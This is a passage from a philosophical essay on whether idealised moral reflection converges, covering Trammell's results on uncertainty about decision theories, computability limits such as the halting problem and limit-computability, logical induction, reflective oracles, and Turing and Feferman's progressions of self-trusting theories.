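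A person who gives credence to both a worst-case and a best-case rule may never settle on a value. Suppose that, for the same gamble, she has 1 percent credence in each of them and 98 percent in expected value at every level. The worst-case rule always gives 0 and the best-case rule always gives 1. Expected value gives 0.99 at first, then about 0.98, and eventually approaches 0.5. Each rule's value converges, but the three limits differ. The limit of 0.5 depends only on her equal credence in the two extreme rules, so it doesn't reflect the 99 percent chance of winning.

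Trammell is somewhat reassured that compromise can spread too. Suppose stubborn theories occupy most levels, but at every tenth level the agent has only the neutral and cautious theories from the earlier example. Those two at least halve the range each time she applies them, so after a hundred levels it is less than a thousandth of its original width. This gives up the Analog Principle, because she uses different theories at different levels. It also requires her to be certain at every tenth level that no stubborn theory is correct, and it is hard to see why she would be more certain there than elsewhere.

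Trammell's second theorem covers a person whose levels continue past all the finite ones into the transfinite ordinals. It no longer assumes continuity or the Analog Principle. It shows that each act has a single value if she accepts the Dominance Principle and has finitely many theories at each level, all complete and on the same cardinal scale.

### Scales that change and orders that matter

Without a common scale, reflection can cycle. In an example by William MacAskill, act B is better than act A by 1 with probability 18/23, and A is better than B by 4 with probability 5/23. The worse act is worth 0 in each case. A person has credence 18/23 in expected value and 5/23 in a theory that takes the square root of each value before averaging. By expected value, A is worth 20/23 and B is worth 18/23, so A is better by 2/23. By the square-root theory, A is worth 10/23 and B is still worth 18/23,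 so B is better by 8/23.

If only the relative sizes of these advantages matter, she can multiply both by 23/2. A is then better by 1 with probability 18/23, and B is better by 4 with probability 5/23. This is the problem she started with, but with the acts swapped. Each further level swaps them again, so she never settles on either act.

Trammell replies that she isn't free to rescale. A claim at any level is about what the act would be worth to her if she knew the theory behind it was correct, so all the levels must use the same units. He also rejects the square-root theory because its results depend on the choice of units. If she divided all the original values by four, the theory would give A the same value as expected value does, 5/23, instead of half as much.

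This answer depends on cardinal values, which Trammell defends partly by arguing that they help solve the regress. That argument will persuade only people who already think the regress has a solution. Tarsney notes that many moral theories are incomplete or don't assign cardinal values. For example, a theory that forbids lying and permits everything else doesn't specify how much worse one lie is than another.

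Even with a common scale and no doubt about the decision theory, the order in which a person deals with her uncertainties can matter. Trammell describes someone who is certain that an act is worth its second-lowest possible value, but is unsure about both morality and the facts. In the illustration below, one act has the values shown, and the other is worth 3 whatever is true.

| | If fact 1 holds | If fact 2 holds | If fact 3 holds |
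|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral theory 1** | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Moral theory 2** | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| **Moral theory 3** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If she considers all nine possibilities together, the first act's second-lowest value is 2, so she prefers the act worth 3. If she first considers the facts for each moral theory separately, she gets 4 every time and prefers the first act. She also gets 4 if she starts with the moral theories. Her verdict is therefore path-dependent even though she has not added another level of uncertainty.

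### What the convergence results require

Under the theorem, a person can be uncertain about decision theories at every level, but she has to be certain of the Dominance Principle. If she doubts it, she needs a way to handle that doubt, and the regress starts again. Trammell acknowledges that such certainty may be rare or never occur. He needs her to be certain of a principle that settles few choices, whereas Tarsney relies on one that settles every choice and applies whether or not she believes it.

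The Dominance Principle also excludes some serious proposals. Tarsney observes that My Favourite Theory isn't compromising. If the most probable theory makes the lowest claim, My Favourite Theory returns that claim unchanged. He is also sympathetic to the idea that reasonable people give some credence to everything except logical falsehoods. Such a person would give some credence to both the worst-case and best-case rules at every level, so her range would never shrink.

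Someone so open-minded would also have infinitely many theories. Tarsney points out that these might assign unboundedly high or low values, in which case there would be no highest or lowest value to start from. Infinitely many compromising theories can be a problem even when values are bounded. Suppose one theory moves a tenth of the way from the lowest possible value to the average, another a hundredth, another a thousandth, and so on. Each compromises, but the bottom of the range never rises, because some theories stay arbitrarily close to it. Trammell's theorem therefore works best for people who have already dismissed most of the alternatives.

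The Analog Principle is also controversial. Its appeal is that the right response to uncertainty shouldn't depend on whether someone is unsure about facts or norms. Weatherson rejects this when he says that Carla must avoid the syrup but Martha may ignore her doubts about meat. But without the principle, a person can't use the same list of theories at every level, so she would need separate opinions about the right theory at the thousandth level and beyond.

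This makes it harder to answer another objection, which Trammell attributes to Tarsney, that rationality can't require finite people to work out the limit of an infinite series. Trammell sets it aside because he is concerned with ideal reasoners. Ordinary people sometimes don't need the full series. The person comparing the first gamble with a sure 0.3 needs only two levels, and she can find the limit with a short calculation. But she can do this only because she knows exactly which theories she believes and how strongly, and few people know that.

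Even when she can't yet tell which option is better, she can work out from the ranges how much she could lose by choosing wrongly. In the example with the worst-case rule, the gamble's range at level 100 runs from 0 to about 0.37, while the alternative is worth 0.0001. She could therefore lose at most 0.0001 in the limit by choosing the gamble, but as far as she can tell from the first hundred levels, she could lose almost 0.37 by choosing the alternative.

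## What can be computed about the endpoint

The person whose two theories converge on one third can calculate that limit quickly instead of going through infinitely many levels. A general method for such shortcuts would be useful. Given a description of any person and how she reflects, it would determine whether her reflection ends and what she finally concludes. Computability theory, the study of which questions a step-by-step method can answer, shows that no method can do this for everyone. It also shows which parts of the task are still possible.

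### The halting problem

In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that is in effect a computer program with unlimited memory. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table of rules determines its next move from the symbol on the current square and the machine's internal setting, which is one of finitely many. Turing machines can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can, and most mathematicians accept that they can carry out every step-by-step method.

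Some programs halt and others run forever. A program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes will halt only if such a number exists, and nobody knows whether one does. The *halting problem* is to find a single method that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt on that input.

No method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. If a program H could do this, we could use it to build another program, D. Given the text of any program p, D runs H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input. D then loops forever if H reports that p would halt, and halts if H reports that p would run forever. So when D is given its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it will halt, and halts if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H can't exist.

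We can still confirm that a program halts by running it until it does. A question is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms every "yes" in finite time, although it may run forever when the answer is "no".

### Recognising a fixed point

Suppose a program can carry out each reflection step, and each state is a finite text of any length. A person's memory can then keep growing, so there are infinitely many possible states. Unlike the trolley agent, she doesn't have to stop or return to an earlier state.

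Whether a person's reflection terminates is semi-decidable. An observer can compare each state with the previous one and report success as soon as two match. The observer can also recognise some failures, because a person who leaves a state and later returns to it will cycle forever. But no method can detect every failure, because such a method would solve the halting problem. A Turing machine's tape contents, head position and internal state together form a finite text, and each move turns this text into another. If each reflection step makes one such move, and leaves the text unchanged once the machine has halted, then reflection terminates exactly when the machine halts.

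This test is too strict for theories that need only a settled verdict. If the person's memory keeps growing, an observer never sees two identical states, so the observer has to judge from the verdict itself.

### Changing one's mind once

Suppose Nora accepts a moral principle, and at each step of her reflection she simulates one more move of a Turing machine M. If M halts, she permanently rejects the principle. She also counts her steps, so her state changes at every step.

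Nora changes her mind at most once, so her verdict will eventually settle no matter which machine she follows. If she rejects the principle, an observer knows that her verdict is final. While she still accepts it, he may not know whether she will ever reject it.

There is no computable bound on how long the observer has to wait, even though he is waiting for a single change of mind. Suppose a program could calculate, from the description of any machine M, a number of steps after which she can no longer change her mind. That program would solve the halting problem, because we could run M for that many steps, and if M hadn't halted by then, it never would.

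Mathematicians have worked out the deadlines for some very small machines that use two symbols and start with a blank tape. Among those with four internal settings that eventually halt, the slowest takes 107 steps. With five settings, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps, as researchers proved in 2024. If Nora follows a five-setting machine and still accepts her principle after that many steps, she will accept it forever. Nobody knows the deadline for six settings, but at least one such machine halts after more steps than a tower of fifteen 10s, in which each 10 is the exponent of the one below.

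Nora's position has a counterpart in ordinary moral reasoning. Someone may check a moral principle against an endless list of possible cases and accept it until she finds a counterexample. Like Nora, she changes her mind at most once, and even after a thousand cases without a counterexample, the next could be one.

### Changing one's mind indefinitely

Iris reverses her verdict whenever a program adds an item to a list. Suppose the program lists twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Her verdict settles only if there are finitely many such pairs. Most mathematicians think there are infinitely many, but nobody has proved it. Watching Iris wouldn't resolve the question, because neither a long pause nor a million reversals would show whether she will reverse her verdict again.

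Someone may one day find a proof about twin primes, but no general method can recognise every settled verdict in cases like Iris's. For any machine M, suppose that her list stays empty while M runs but grows forever once M halts. Her verdict then settles exactly when M never halts, so a method for recognising every settled verdict would also recognise every machine that never halts. Combined with simply running M, that method would solve the halting problem.

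It is also impossible for any method to recognise every case in which her verdict never settles. Suppose the list grows with each move of M and stops growing if M halts. Her verdict then keeps changing exactly when M never halts, so a method that recognised every such case would again solve the halting problem.

Logicians rank such questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate in their definitions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use this ranking, the arithmetical hierarchy, to measure how far certain ideals of rational behaviour are from being computable. Applied to reflection, it separates three questions:

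| Question | Definition of "yes" | Level | Can a program confirm every "yes"? | Can a program confirm every "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the whole state reach a fixed point? | There is a step that changes nothing. | Sigma-1 | Yes | No |
| Will the present verdict last forever? | For every later step, the verdict is the same. | Pi-1 | No | Yes |
| Does the verdict ever stop changing? | There is a step such that, for every later step, the verdict is the same. | Sigma-2 | No | No |

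### Answers by trial and error

In 1965, E. Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam each studied programs that can change their answers. A question is *limit-computable* if some program gives the right answer in every case after finitely many revisions, even if it never indicates that its answer is final. The halting problem is limit-computable, because a program can answer "no" at first and switch to "yes" if the machine halts. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies the same definition to agents that revise their outputs, and notes that the definition does not guarantee a computable bound on when the last revision happens.

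The limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959, shows that a yes-or-no question is limit-computable, meaning that trial and error can eventually settle on the right answer, if and only if a program with a *halting oracle* could answer it outright. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly answers any question about whether a program halts.

With a halting oracle, we can find a trial-and-error program's final answer by asking whether its answer will change after step 1, after step 2, and so on. Each of these is a halting question, since a search for the next change halts only if there is one. At the first "no", we have the final answer. Conversely, a program without an oracle can use trial and error to reproduce a calculation that relies on one. It assumes that every machine runs forever until it sees one halt, and redoes the calculation whenever an assumption turns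 out to be false. The original calculation consults the oracle only finitely often, so the assumptions it depends on are eventually all correct.

If a person's verdict is sure to settle, her final verdict is limit-computable, because an observer can follow her reflection and always report her current view. But even trial and error can't determine in general whether a person's verdict will settle. Suppose a program G could. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain a description of itself, so we can construct a person who applies G to herself. Whenever G currently predicts that her verdict will settle, she reverses it, and otherwise she leaves it alone. If G ends up predicting that her verdict will settle, she keeps reversing it forever, and if G ends up predicting that it won't, she eventually stops changing it, so G is wrong in either case.

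*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes numbers that a program can calculate to any precision chosen in advance from those it can only approach with unknown precision. The weight given to future people's interests was of the first kind, because each step narrowed it down by a known amount. Nora has no such guarantee, so however long she has accepted her principle, she might ultimately reject it.

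Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, because an ordinary machine can't approximate anything harder. A similar requirement for idealised values would allow procedures whose verdicts always settle eventually, even if nobody can tell when, and exclude those that need a halting oracle. Adding more checks to a procedure doesn't necessarily make it harder to compute. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* points out that an extra layer in an agent's design doesn't automatically amount to taking a limit. If ten copies of a person review her conclusion and a program can carry out the whole review in finite time, the result is still computable in the ordinary sense.

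### Beliefs that converge without a deadline

Researchers have built formal models of reasoning that settle in this way. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) studies uncertainty about mathematical statements. Someone can know exactly how a calculation works and still be unsure of the result because she hasn't had time to do it. The paper's program assigns probabilities to such statements and revises them every day, while a slower process lists theorems.

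"Logical Induction" treats the probabilities that a program assigns to mathematical statements as market prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 50 percent is a price of 50 cents. The program is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices at limited risk. For example, if the program kept selling shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents after the statement had been proved, a trader could buy one every day and gain 50 cents each time.

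This requirement forces every price to converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, shares in theorems cost $1 and shares in contradictions cost nothing. Shares in statements that the axioms neither prove nor refute end up at prices in between.

But Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can compute a deadline by which any logical inductor's prices for theorems must settle near $1. Suppose a program could take any statement and margin of error, and return a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1 if the statement is a theorem. We could then decide whether a statement is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses the deadline for some margin. If the statement is a theorem, we would eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below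 $1, so the price would miss the deadline for a small enough margin. We could therefore decide what is provable, which is impossible for any consistent theory that can describe computations.

If each reflection step is a program, a claim such as "Nora will still accept her principle after a billion steps" is a claim about a calculation. A logical inductor could assign a probability to it long before anyone did the calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if an efficient method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor eventually assigns a high probability to their halting, often well before it could run them. If the programs never halt, it at least eventually assigns a low probability to their halting within a very long time. So we may be able to make good forecasts about the endpoint of reflection even when we can't be certain, but Garrabrant and colleagues describe their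 algorithm as impractical.

### Reflection that predicts itself

A person may also try to predict her own conclusions, or those of people who are trying to predict hers. This can lead to contradictions, as with the person who applied G to herself. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, avoid these contradictions with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will output 1 with a probability greater than p, even if the program itself consults the device.

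*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains what happens when a program is written to contradict the oracle. The program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer implies. Any fixed answer is wrong, because the program never outputs 1 if the answer is always yes and always outputs 1 if it is always no. The oracle avoids this by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle's definition permits any answer in that case.

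Leike and colleagues prove that one reflective oracle is limit-computable. They list all possible questions and search for answers in stages. At stage k, the search has provisional answers to the first k questions and runs the programs for k steps to check that the answers fit. If it can't extend them to the next question, it goes back and changes an earlier answer. There are finitely many options at each stage, so it can return to any stage only finitely often. The search never ends, but every answer approaches a final value. Leike and colleagues also show that reflective oracles are not computable and can't serve as halting oracles.

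A person could work through an endless list of moral questions in a similar way. Suppose she answers each question yes or no, trying yes first, and can check any finite set of answers for conflicts. When she can't continue without a conflict, she goes back to the latest question with an untried answer. If all the questions can be answered without conflict, each of her answers will eventually settle. Her first ten answers can change at most 1,023 times, because there are 1,024 possible combinations and she never returns to one she has abandoned. But she may discover a conflict among them only after answering a million later questions, so she can't tell when they have settled. If every complete set of answers contains a conflict, she will find this out after finitely many steps, because she will run out of combinations to try.

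A person who never runs out of questions can still reach a final answer to each one. But her answers may depend on the order of the questions and on her habit of trying "yes" first, so someone else could use the same method and end up with different values.

Wyeth and colleagues extended reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also found that the 2016 paper had not fully solved its game theory problem, which was to find a large set of strategies that contains the best strategy for a player who expects her opponents to choose from the same set. They corrected the solution, used it to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices, and showed that all of their results are still limit-computable. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) studies machines that repeatedly certify their own behaviour. It proves that no machine with a finite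 time limit is a fixed point of this process, although a fixed point exists as the limit of infinitely many rounds.

### Is there always a finite proof of the limit?

Trammell is more optimistic about uncertainty over decision theories. He treats an act's value in the limit as a logical consequence of the person's finite choice problem. Because first-order logic is complete, he infers that some finite proof determines that value.

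Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 guarantees that every first-order consequence of a set of axioms has a finite proof. Whether it applies here depends on how the person's theories are described. Her choice problem may be finite, but a decision theory assigns a value to each of infinitely many possible gambles. There are also more continuous functions than finite texts, so most of the theories that meet Trammell's conditions have no finite description, and no finite proof could specify which of them it was about.

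Suppose, then, that she considers only theories that a program can calculate to any precision. The example with the limit of one third shows that this is still not enough. Its cautious theory valued an act by starting from the expected value and moving halfway down to the lowest value. Replace "halfway" with a fraction c, defined in terms of some Turing machine M. If M never halts, c is 1/2, and if M halts at step h, c is 1/2 + 1/2ʰ⁺¹. The person can calculate c as precisely as she likes by running M for long enough. All of Trammell's conditions still hold, since there are two theories, both are complete and continuous, and both compromise at every level. The same method as before gives the limit for the gamble between 0 and 1:

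value = (1 − c)/(2 − c)

The gamble is worth exactly 1/3 if M never halts. If M halts at step 10, c is about 0.5005 and the gamble is worth slightly less, about 0.3331.

Suppose that for every machine M there were a finite proof of the gamble's exact value from some fixed list of true axioms. We could search through all the proofs until we found the value, and then use it to determine whether M halts. No procedure can do this for every machine, so there must be machines for which the value is exactly 1/3 but the axioms don't prove it.

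This doesn't contradict the completeness theorem, because that theorem covers only what is true in every structure that satisfies the axioms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) points out that first-order axioms always allow unintended structures as well as the ordinary whole numbers. Some of these contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary one. If the axioms don't prove that M runs forever, then M halts at an extra step in one of these structures, and the gamble is worth slightly less than 1/3 there. The value is therefore definite, but it doesn't hold in every structure that satisfies the axioms, as the theorem requires.

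Much of Trammell's claim still holds. In his own example, the short calculation is a finite proof of the limit. More generally, if a program can calculate the theories, a person can find any act's value to any precision by going up enough levels. She can therefore prove that one act is better than another whenever it is, but she may be unable to prove that two acts are equally good.

Trammell's agent loses nothing by choosing either of two equally good acts, so it matters little in practice if she can't tell whether they are tied. Leike and Hutter met the same difficulty with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that weights every computable environment by its simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI isn't limit-computable, partly because it is hard to determine whether two actions are tied. Leike and Hutter therefore construct a limit-computable agent whose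 actions are at most slightly worse than the best. Trammell's agent could likewise choose an act at most 0.001 worse than the best.

She would still have to know that her theories meet his conditions. According to a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, no general method can decide any non-trivial question about what programs compute, as opposed to how they are written (such as how many lines they have). So no program can determine, for every description of a decision theory, whether the theory returns a value for all gambles, or whether it always compromises. She has to prove these properties for her own theories, or choose theories simple enough that the properties are obvious.

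### From impossible methods to actual people

The halting problem limits every step-by-step method, whether a person or a machine carries it out. Motherboard's *Does the Halting Problem Mean No Moral Robots* reported that Matthias Englert and colleagues in Darmstadt had used it to argue that a robot can't be relied on to make correct ethical decisions, whatever values and principles its designers give it. Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can’t Be Moral*, argues that because of it, machines that infer their moral principles from the bottom up can't reason morally as humans do. The halting problem can support that contrast with humans only if human moral reasoning isn't a step-by-step method. Even a method that fails in some cases may answer most of the questions that anyone asks.

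The theorem rules out a single method that works for every machine Nora might be following, but it doesn't imply that any particular person's endpoint is unknowable. If the question is only whether Nora will always accept her principle, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the correct answer. People can prove what many individual programs will do, and *Proving programs terminate using well orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (2011) describes ways to do so. One way is to find a quantity that falls at every step but can't fall forever, much as the rising score guaranteed that the trolley agent's reflection would end.

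This reply doesn't work in every case. Suppose Nora's machine searches for a contradiction in the axioms she uses for all her proofs. If the axioms are consistent, she will accept her principle forever. But Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent theory can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. So Nora can't prove from her axioms that her verdict is final. Someone with stronger axioms could prove it, but would face the same difficulty with a machine that searched for a contradiction in those stronger axioms.

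People could also limit themselves to procedures that are sure to end. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose something similar for AI systems. They accept that no method can decide whether an arbitrary system meets a given standard of behaviour, so they propose building systems from operations that engineers have already proved to be safe and requiring every system to halt after finitely many steps. This is sensible advice for engineers, who can choose what to build, but a subjectivist who thinks a particular idealisation procedure makes things valuable isn't free to replace it with a more predictable one unless the person's own attitudes favour the replacement.

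Another reply is that human memory is limited. A person with finitely many possible states must eventually reach a fixed point or a cycle, and an observer can find out which. The observer can follow two copies of the person's reflection, one twice as fast as the other, until both are in the same state, and then check whether another step changes that state, which would mean a cycle. This may take a very long time, because a state that fits into a thousand bytes, about the length of a long paragraph, has roughly 10²⁴⁰⁸ possible values. Computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every such case, and most doubt that there is one. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that how long a computation takes matters to philosophy. A person who has to forget old arguments to make room for new ones may also reach a different endpoint from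 someone who can remember them all.

Ethics can be computationally demanding even without endless reflection. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines the computational demands of different moral theories. Consequentialists have to consider a rapidly growing number of possible outcomes, people who follow moral rules have to infer their obligations, and virtue ethicists have to learn from examples.

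Perhaps the hardest cases are rare. In 2006, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov showed that for one standard type of Turing machine, whose tape ends on one side, a simple program solves the halting problem for almost all machines. The proportion it misses shrinks towards zero as the machines get larger. The program works because most of these machines soon run off the end of the tape, so the result doesn't carry over to every type of machine.

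People's ways of reflecting are not a random sample of programs either. If someone's remaining doubts concern a few cases she can examine one by one, her reflection may be easy to follow to its end. But if she accepts a principle only as long as no counterexample turns up among infinitely many cases, then, like Nora, she can't be certain her verdict is final unless she finds a counterexample or a proof that covers all the cases.

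## Reflection continued past every finite stage

Nora can't be certain that her verdict is final because the machine she simulates may always have another move. If there were a stage after all those moves, she could look back from it and see whether the machine had ever halted. Some theories of idealised values seem to need such a stage. Rawls's wide reflective equilibrium is an example, because there may be no last principle to consider. Mathematicians can describe stages that come after infinitely many others, and further stages after those.

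### Counting past infinity

The *ordinals* continue the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first ordinal greater than all of these is ω (omega). The ordinals then continue with ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, later reaching ω × 2, and much later ω × ω. The ordinal 5 comes immediately after 4, and ω + 1 comes immediately after ω. Ordinals such as ω and ω × 2, which don't come immediately after any other ordinal, are called limit ordinals.

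An ordinary list can have this structure. Listing all the even numbers first and then all the odd ones gives 0, 2, 4, …, 1, 3, 5, …. Infinitely many numbers come before 1, so it is in position ω, and 3 is in position ω + 1.

In the model of reflection, the step f takes a person from each stage to the next. It determines her state at stage ω + 1 from her state at ω, but it can't determine her state at ω, because no stage comes immediately before ω. Continuing past the finite stages therefore requires a *limit rule*. For the donor who keeps halving the distance to 60 percent, the obvious rule is to take the number that her budgets approach. At stage ω she then gives exactly 60 percent to local causes, and this is a fixed point because there is no distance left to halve. There is no obvious rule for Francene, because she has planned each of her three holidays infinitely often and her plans don't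 approach any of them.

### What a theory can't prove about itself

Reflection can continue past every finite stage when a person keeps adding trust in her own principles. Logicians have studied this most thoroughly for theories of arithmetic whose axioms a program can list. If such a theory T is consistent, it can't prove that it is. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which limited what Nora could prove about her own axioms.

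The proof uses a sentence G that is true if and only if T doesn't prove it. If T proved G, it could also prove that such a proof exists, and therefore that G is false, so T would be inconsistent. So a consistent T doesn't prove G. This argument is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which no consistent T can do.

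*Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T already proves φ. T can therefore prove that its proofs of a particular conclusion are reliable only when that assurance isn't needed to establish the conclusion. Suppose Nora's moral principles form such a theory, and she wants to derive from them that if they prove a certain lie permissible, then it is permissible. She can derive this only if her principles already prove that the lie is permissible.

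Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) note in *Feferman's Completeness Theorem* that Löb's theorem is in effect a restatement of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", and add the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged theory proves that T doesn't prove φ, which amounts to proving its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged theory is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

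### Adding trust, stage by stage

A person who can't prove that her axioms are consistent can still adopt that claim as a new axiom. In his 1938 dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (published in 1939), Turing examined what happens if someone keeps doing this.

Let T₀ be a theory whose axioms are all true. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that T₀ is consistent, let T₂ be T₁ with the added axiom that T₁ is consistent, and so on. By Gödel's theorem, each theory is stronger than the one before, so no finite stage is a fixed point. At stage ω, the limit rule pools all the axioms so far. This pooled theory proves the consistency of each earlier one. But a program can still list its axioms, so the theory can't prove its own consistency, and the theory at stage ω + 1 is stronger again.

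Reflection can lead to a contradiction even when the original axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, someone can add to arithmetic the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent without creating a contradiction. But if she then adds the axiom that her enlarged theory is consistent, she contradicts herself, because the enlarged theory includes arithmetic and can be consistent only if arithmetic is.

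Turing proved that if a machine never halts, there is a progression that proves this by stage ω + 1. Nora seems to need such a proof. But if she had a general way to find the right progression, she could solve the halting problem.

Nora cannot do this because a progression depends on how she describes her axioms. To state that a theory is consistent, she has to specify its axioms, and several descriptions can fit the same axioms. Suppose she describes hers as "the usual axioms, and also 0 = 1 if M ever halts". If M never halts, these are the usual axioms. If she adds that the axioms under this description are consistent, she can immediately conclude that M never halts, since otherwise 0 = 1 would be one of them. But she has no reason to trust the axioms under this description unless she already knows that M never halts.

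Turing's proof uses the same trick in the way it names an ordinal. The theory at stage ω pools the axioms of the stages that a program lists. Turing's program lists 0, 1, 2 and so on while M runs, but switches to ω + 1 if M halts. The theory at ω would then include the axiom that it is itself consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. At stage ω + 1, the axiom that the theory at ω is consistent therefore implies that M never halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* points out that this proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency axioms from the earlier stages.

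### Feferman's theorem

Turing also considered a stronger form of trust called *local reflection*, which adds the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. He conjectured that progressions of this kind would prove every truth of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962, but showed that progressions based on *uniform reflection* do prove every such truth. For each property that the language of arithmetic can express, uniform reflection adds a single axiom that any number has the property if T proves that it does.

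Feferman showed that for every truth of arithmetic, some progression proves it before stage ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found how far one has to go for different kinds of sentences. Their result covers Iris, who reverses her verdict whenever another pair of twin primes turns up. Some progression of length ω + 1 proves the correct answer to whether her verdict ever settles.

As with Turing's theorem, this doesn't help anyone find the answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recognising the right name for an ordinal is at least as hard as recognising that the sentence in question is true. *Truth and Turing* calls the insight into mathematical knowledge that Turing's theorem seems to give "illusory". Trying every name wouldn't work either, because some supposed names don't name ordinals, and theories built on them may be inconsistent. Telling which names are genuine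 is harder than any question in the arithmetical hierarchy.

The choice of names also affects how much a person learns. *Consistency of formal systems*, a post on a mailing list for logicians, reports that Feferman and Clifford Spector showed that uniform reflection can continue through all the ordinals that programs can describe and still miss some truths of the simplest kind, such as that a certain machine never halts. Two people could therefore start from the same true axioms, go equally far, and end up able to prove different things. Unlike two trolley agents who end with different theories, they would never contradict each other, because everything either proved would be true.

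Self-trust still has some value despite these tricks. Pakhomov and colleagues note that if people use only natural names for ordinals, the number of stages they need to obtain a theory measures its strength. According to *Progressions of theories*, another post on the mailing list, a stage captures part of a person's implicit knowledge if she knows that its name really names an ordinal.

### Endorsing one's own principles

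Someone who accepts a set of principles but thinks they are inconsistent seems confused. *Truth and Turing* asks who would work in ordinary arithmetic if they believed it was inconsistent. If accepting principles commits a person to the claim that they are consistent, it seems to commit her to the consistency of the larger set that includes this claim too, and so on through all the stages.

Whether she can reasonably stop depends on whether accepting a theory obliges her to accept certain statements it can't prove or, as on a weaker view, merely entitles her to. *Reflecting on believability* draws this distinction. If she is obliged, she can never finish, because at every stage there is something she ought to accept and hasn't. If she is only entitled, she can stop at any stage without being irrational. The philosopher Walter Dean has argued that some grounds for accepting a theory justify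 that theory and nothing stronger. Someone with such grounds would have a good reason to stop.

Feferman later proposed the reflective closure of a theory, which is meant to contain everything a person ought to accept once she accepts the theory. Another logician asked why one should not then repeat the process on the closure itself. Koskensilta (2004) replied in *Proof "from the book"* that this could commit a person to claims about truth beyond those she had implicitly accepted. On this view, she can stop after one application because the closure already covers everything she was originally committed to.

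The analogy with values is limited. Consistency axioms concern which proofs exist, so they change a moral verdict only if it depends on such facts, as Nora's does. Someone who condemns a betrayal could add trust in her principles at every stage and never change her mind about the betrayal. Uniform reflection, however, can have moral consequences. If a person can show that her principles prove lying wrong in each of infinitely many cases, uniform reflection lets her conclude that it is wrong in all of them.

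Most people also don't trust their principles completely. Someone can think her moral outlook is mostly right and still expect to find a mistake in it, so she wouldn't want to add an axiom that it contains no mistakes. If she found one, Turing's progression would give her no way to remove it. Self-trust is also as easy for someone with terrible values as for anyone else. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could build a progression from that value, and nothing in it would lead her to question that goal.

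### Steps that only add, and steps that retract

A person who only adds judgments must stop changing them at some ordinal stage, provided that her method of reflection can be applied to any set of judgments. Suppose a woman begins with no view about whose interests count and assumes that there will be infinitely many generations. Starting with her own generation, she accepts at each step that one more generation's interests count as much as anyone's. She adopts the principle that all generations count equally only after she has accepted this for each of them. At every finite stage, there are generations she hasn't considered. By stage ω she has accepted the claim for every generation, at stage ω + 1 she adopts the principle, and after that nothing changes.

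Logicians call a step *monotone* if starting with additional sentences never removes any from the result. Suppose a person starts with no sentences and repeats a monotone step, and at each limit stage she accepts every sentence she accepted at earlier stages. She never has to retract a sentence. Each step before the fixed point adds at least one sentence, and there are more ordinal stages than sentences in any language, so at some stage the step adds nothing new.

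Turing's progression only adds axioms, yet it has no final stage. This doesn't contradict the argument, because his step works only on sets of axioms that a program can list. Programs can describe only some of the ordinals, and there is no last ordinal among those. Beyond them, there may be no program that lists the axioms.

A step that can retract sentences may never settle, however many stages there are. The standard example is the *liar*, the sentence "This sentence is not true." If we suppose that it isn't true, then what it says is the case, so it is true, but if we suppose that it is true, then it isn't. Hans Herzberger and Anil Gupta independently built theories around this back-and-forth reasoning, and Gupta and Nuel Belnap developed the approach in a 1993 book. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995) explains, in these theories we start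 with a guess about which sentences are true, work out which sentences would be true given that guess, and use the result as the next guess.

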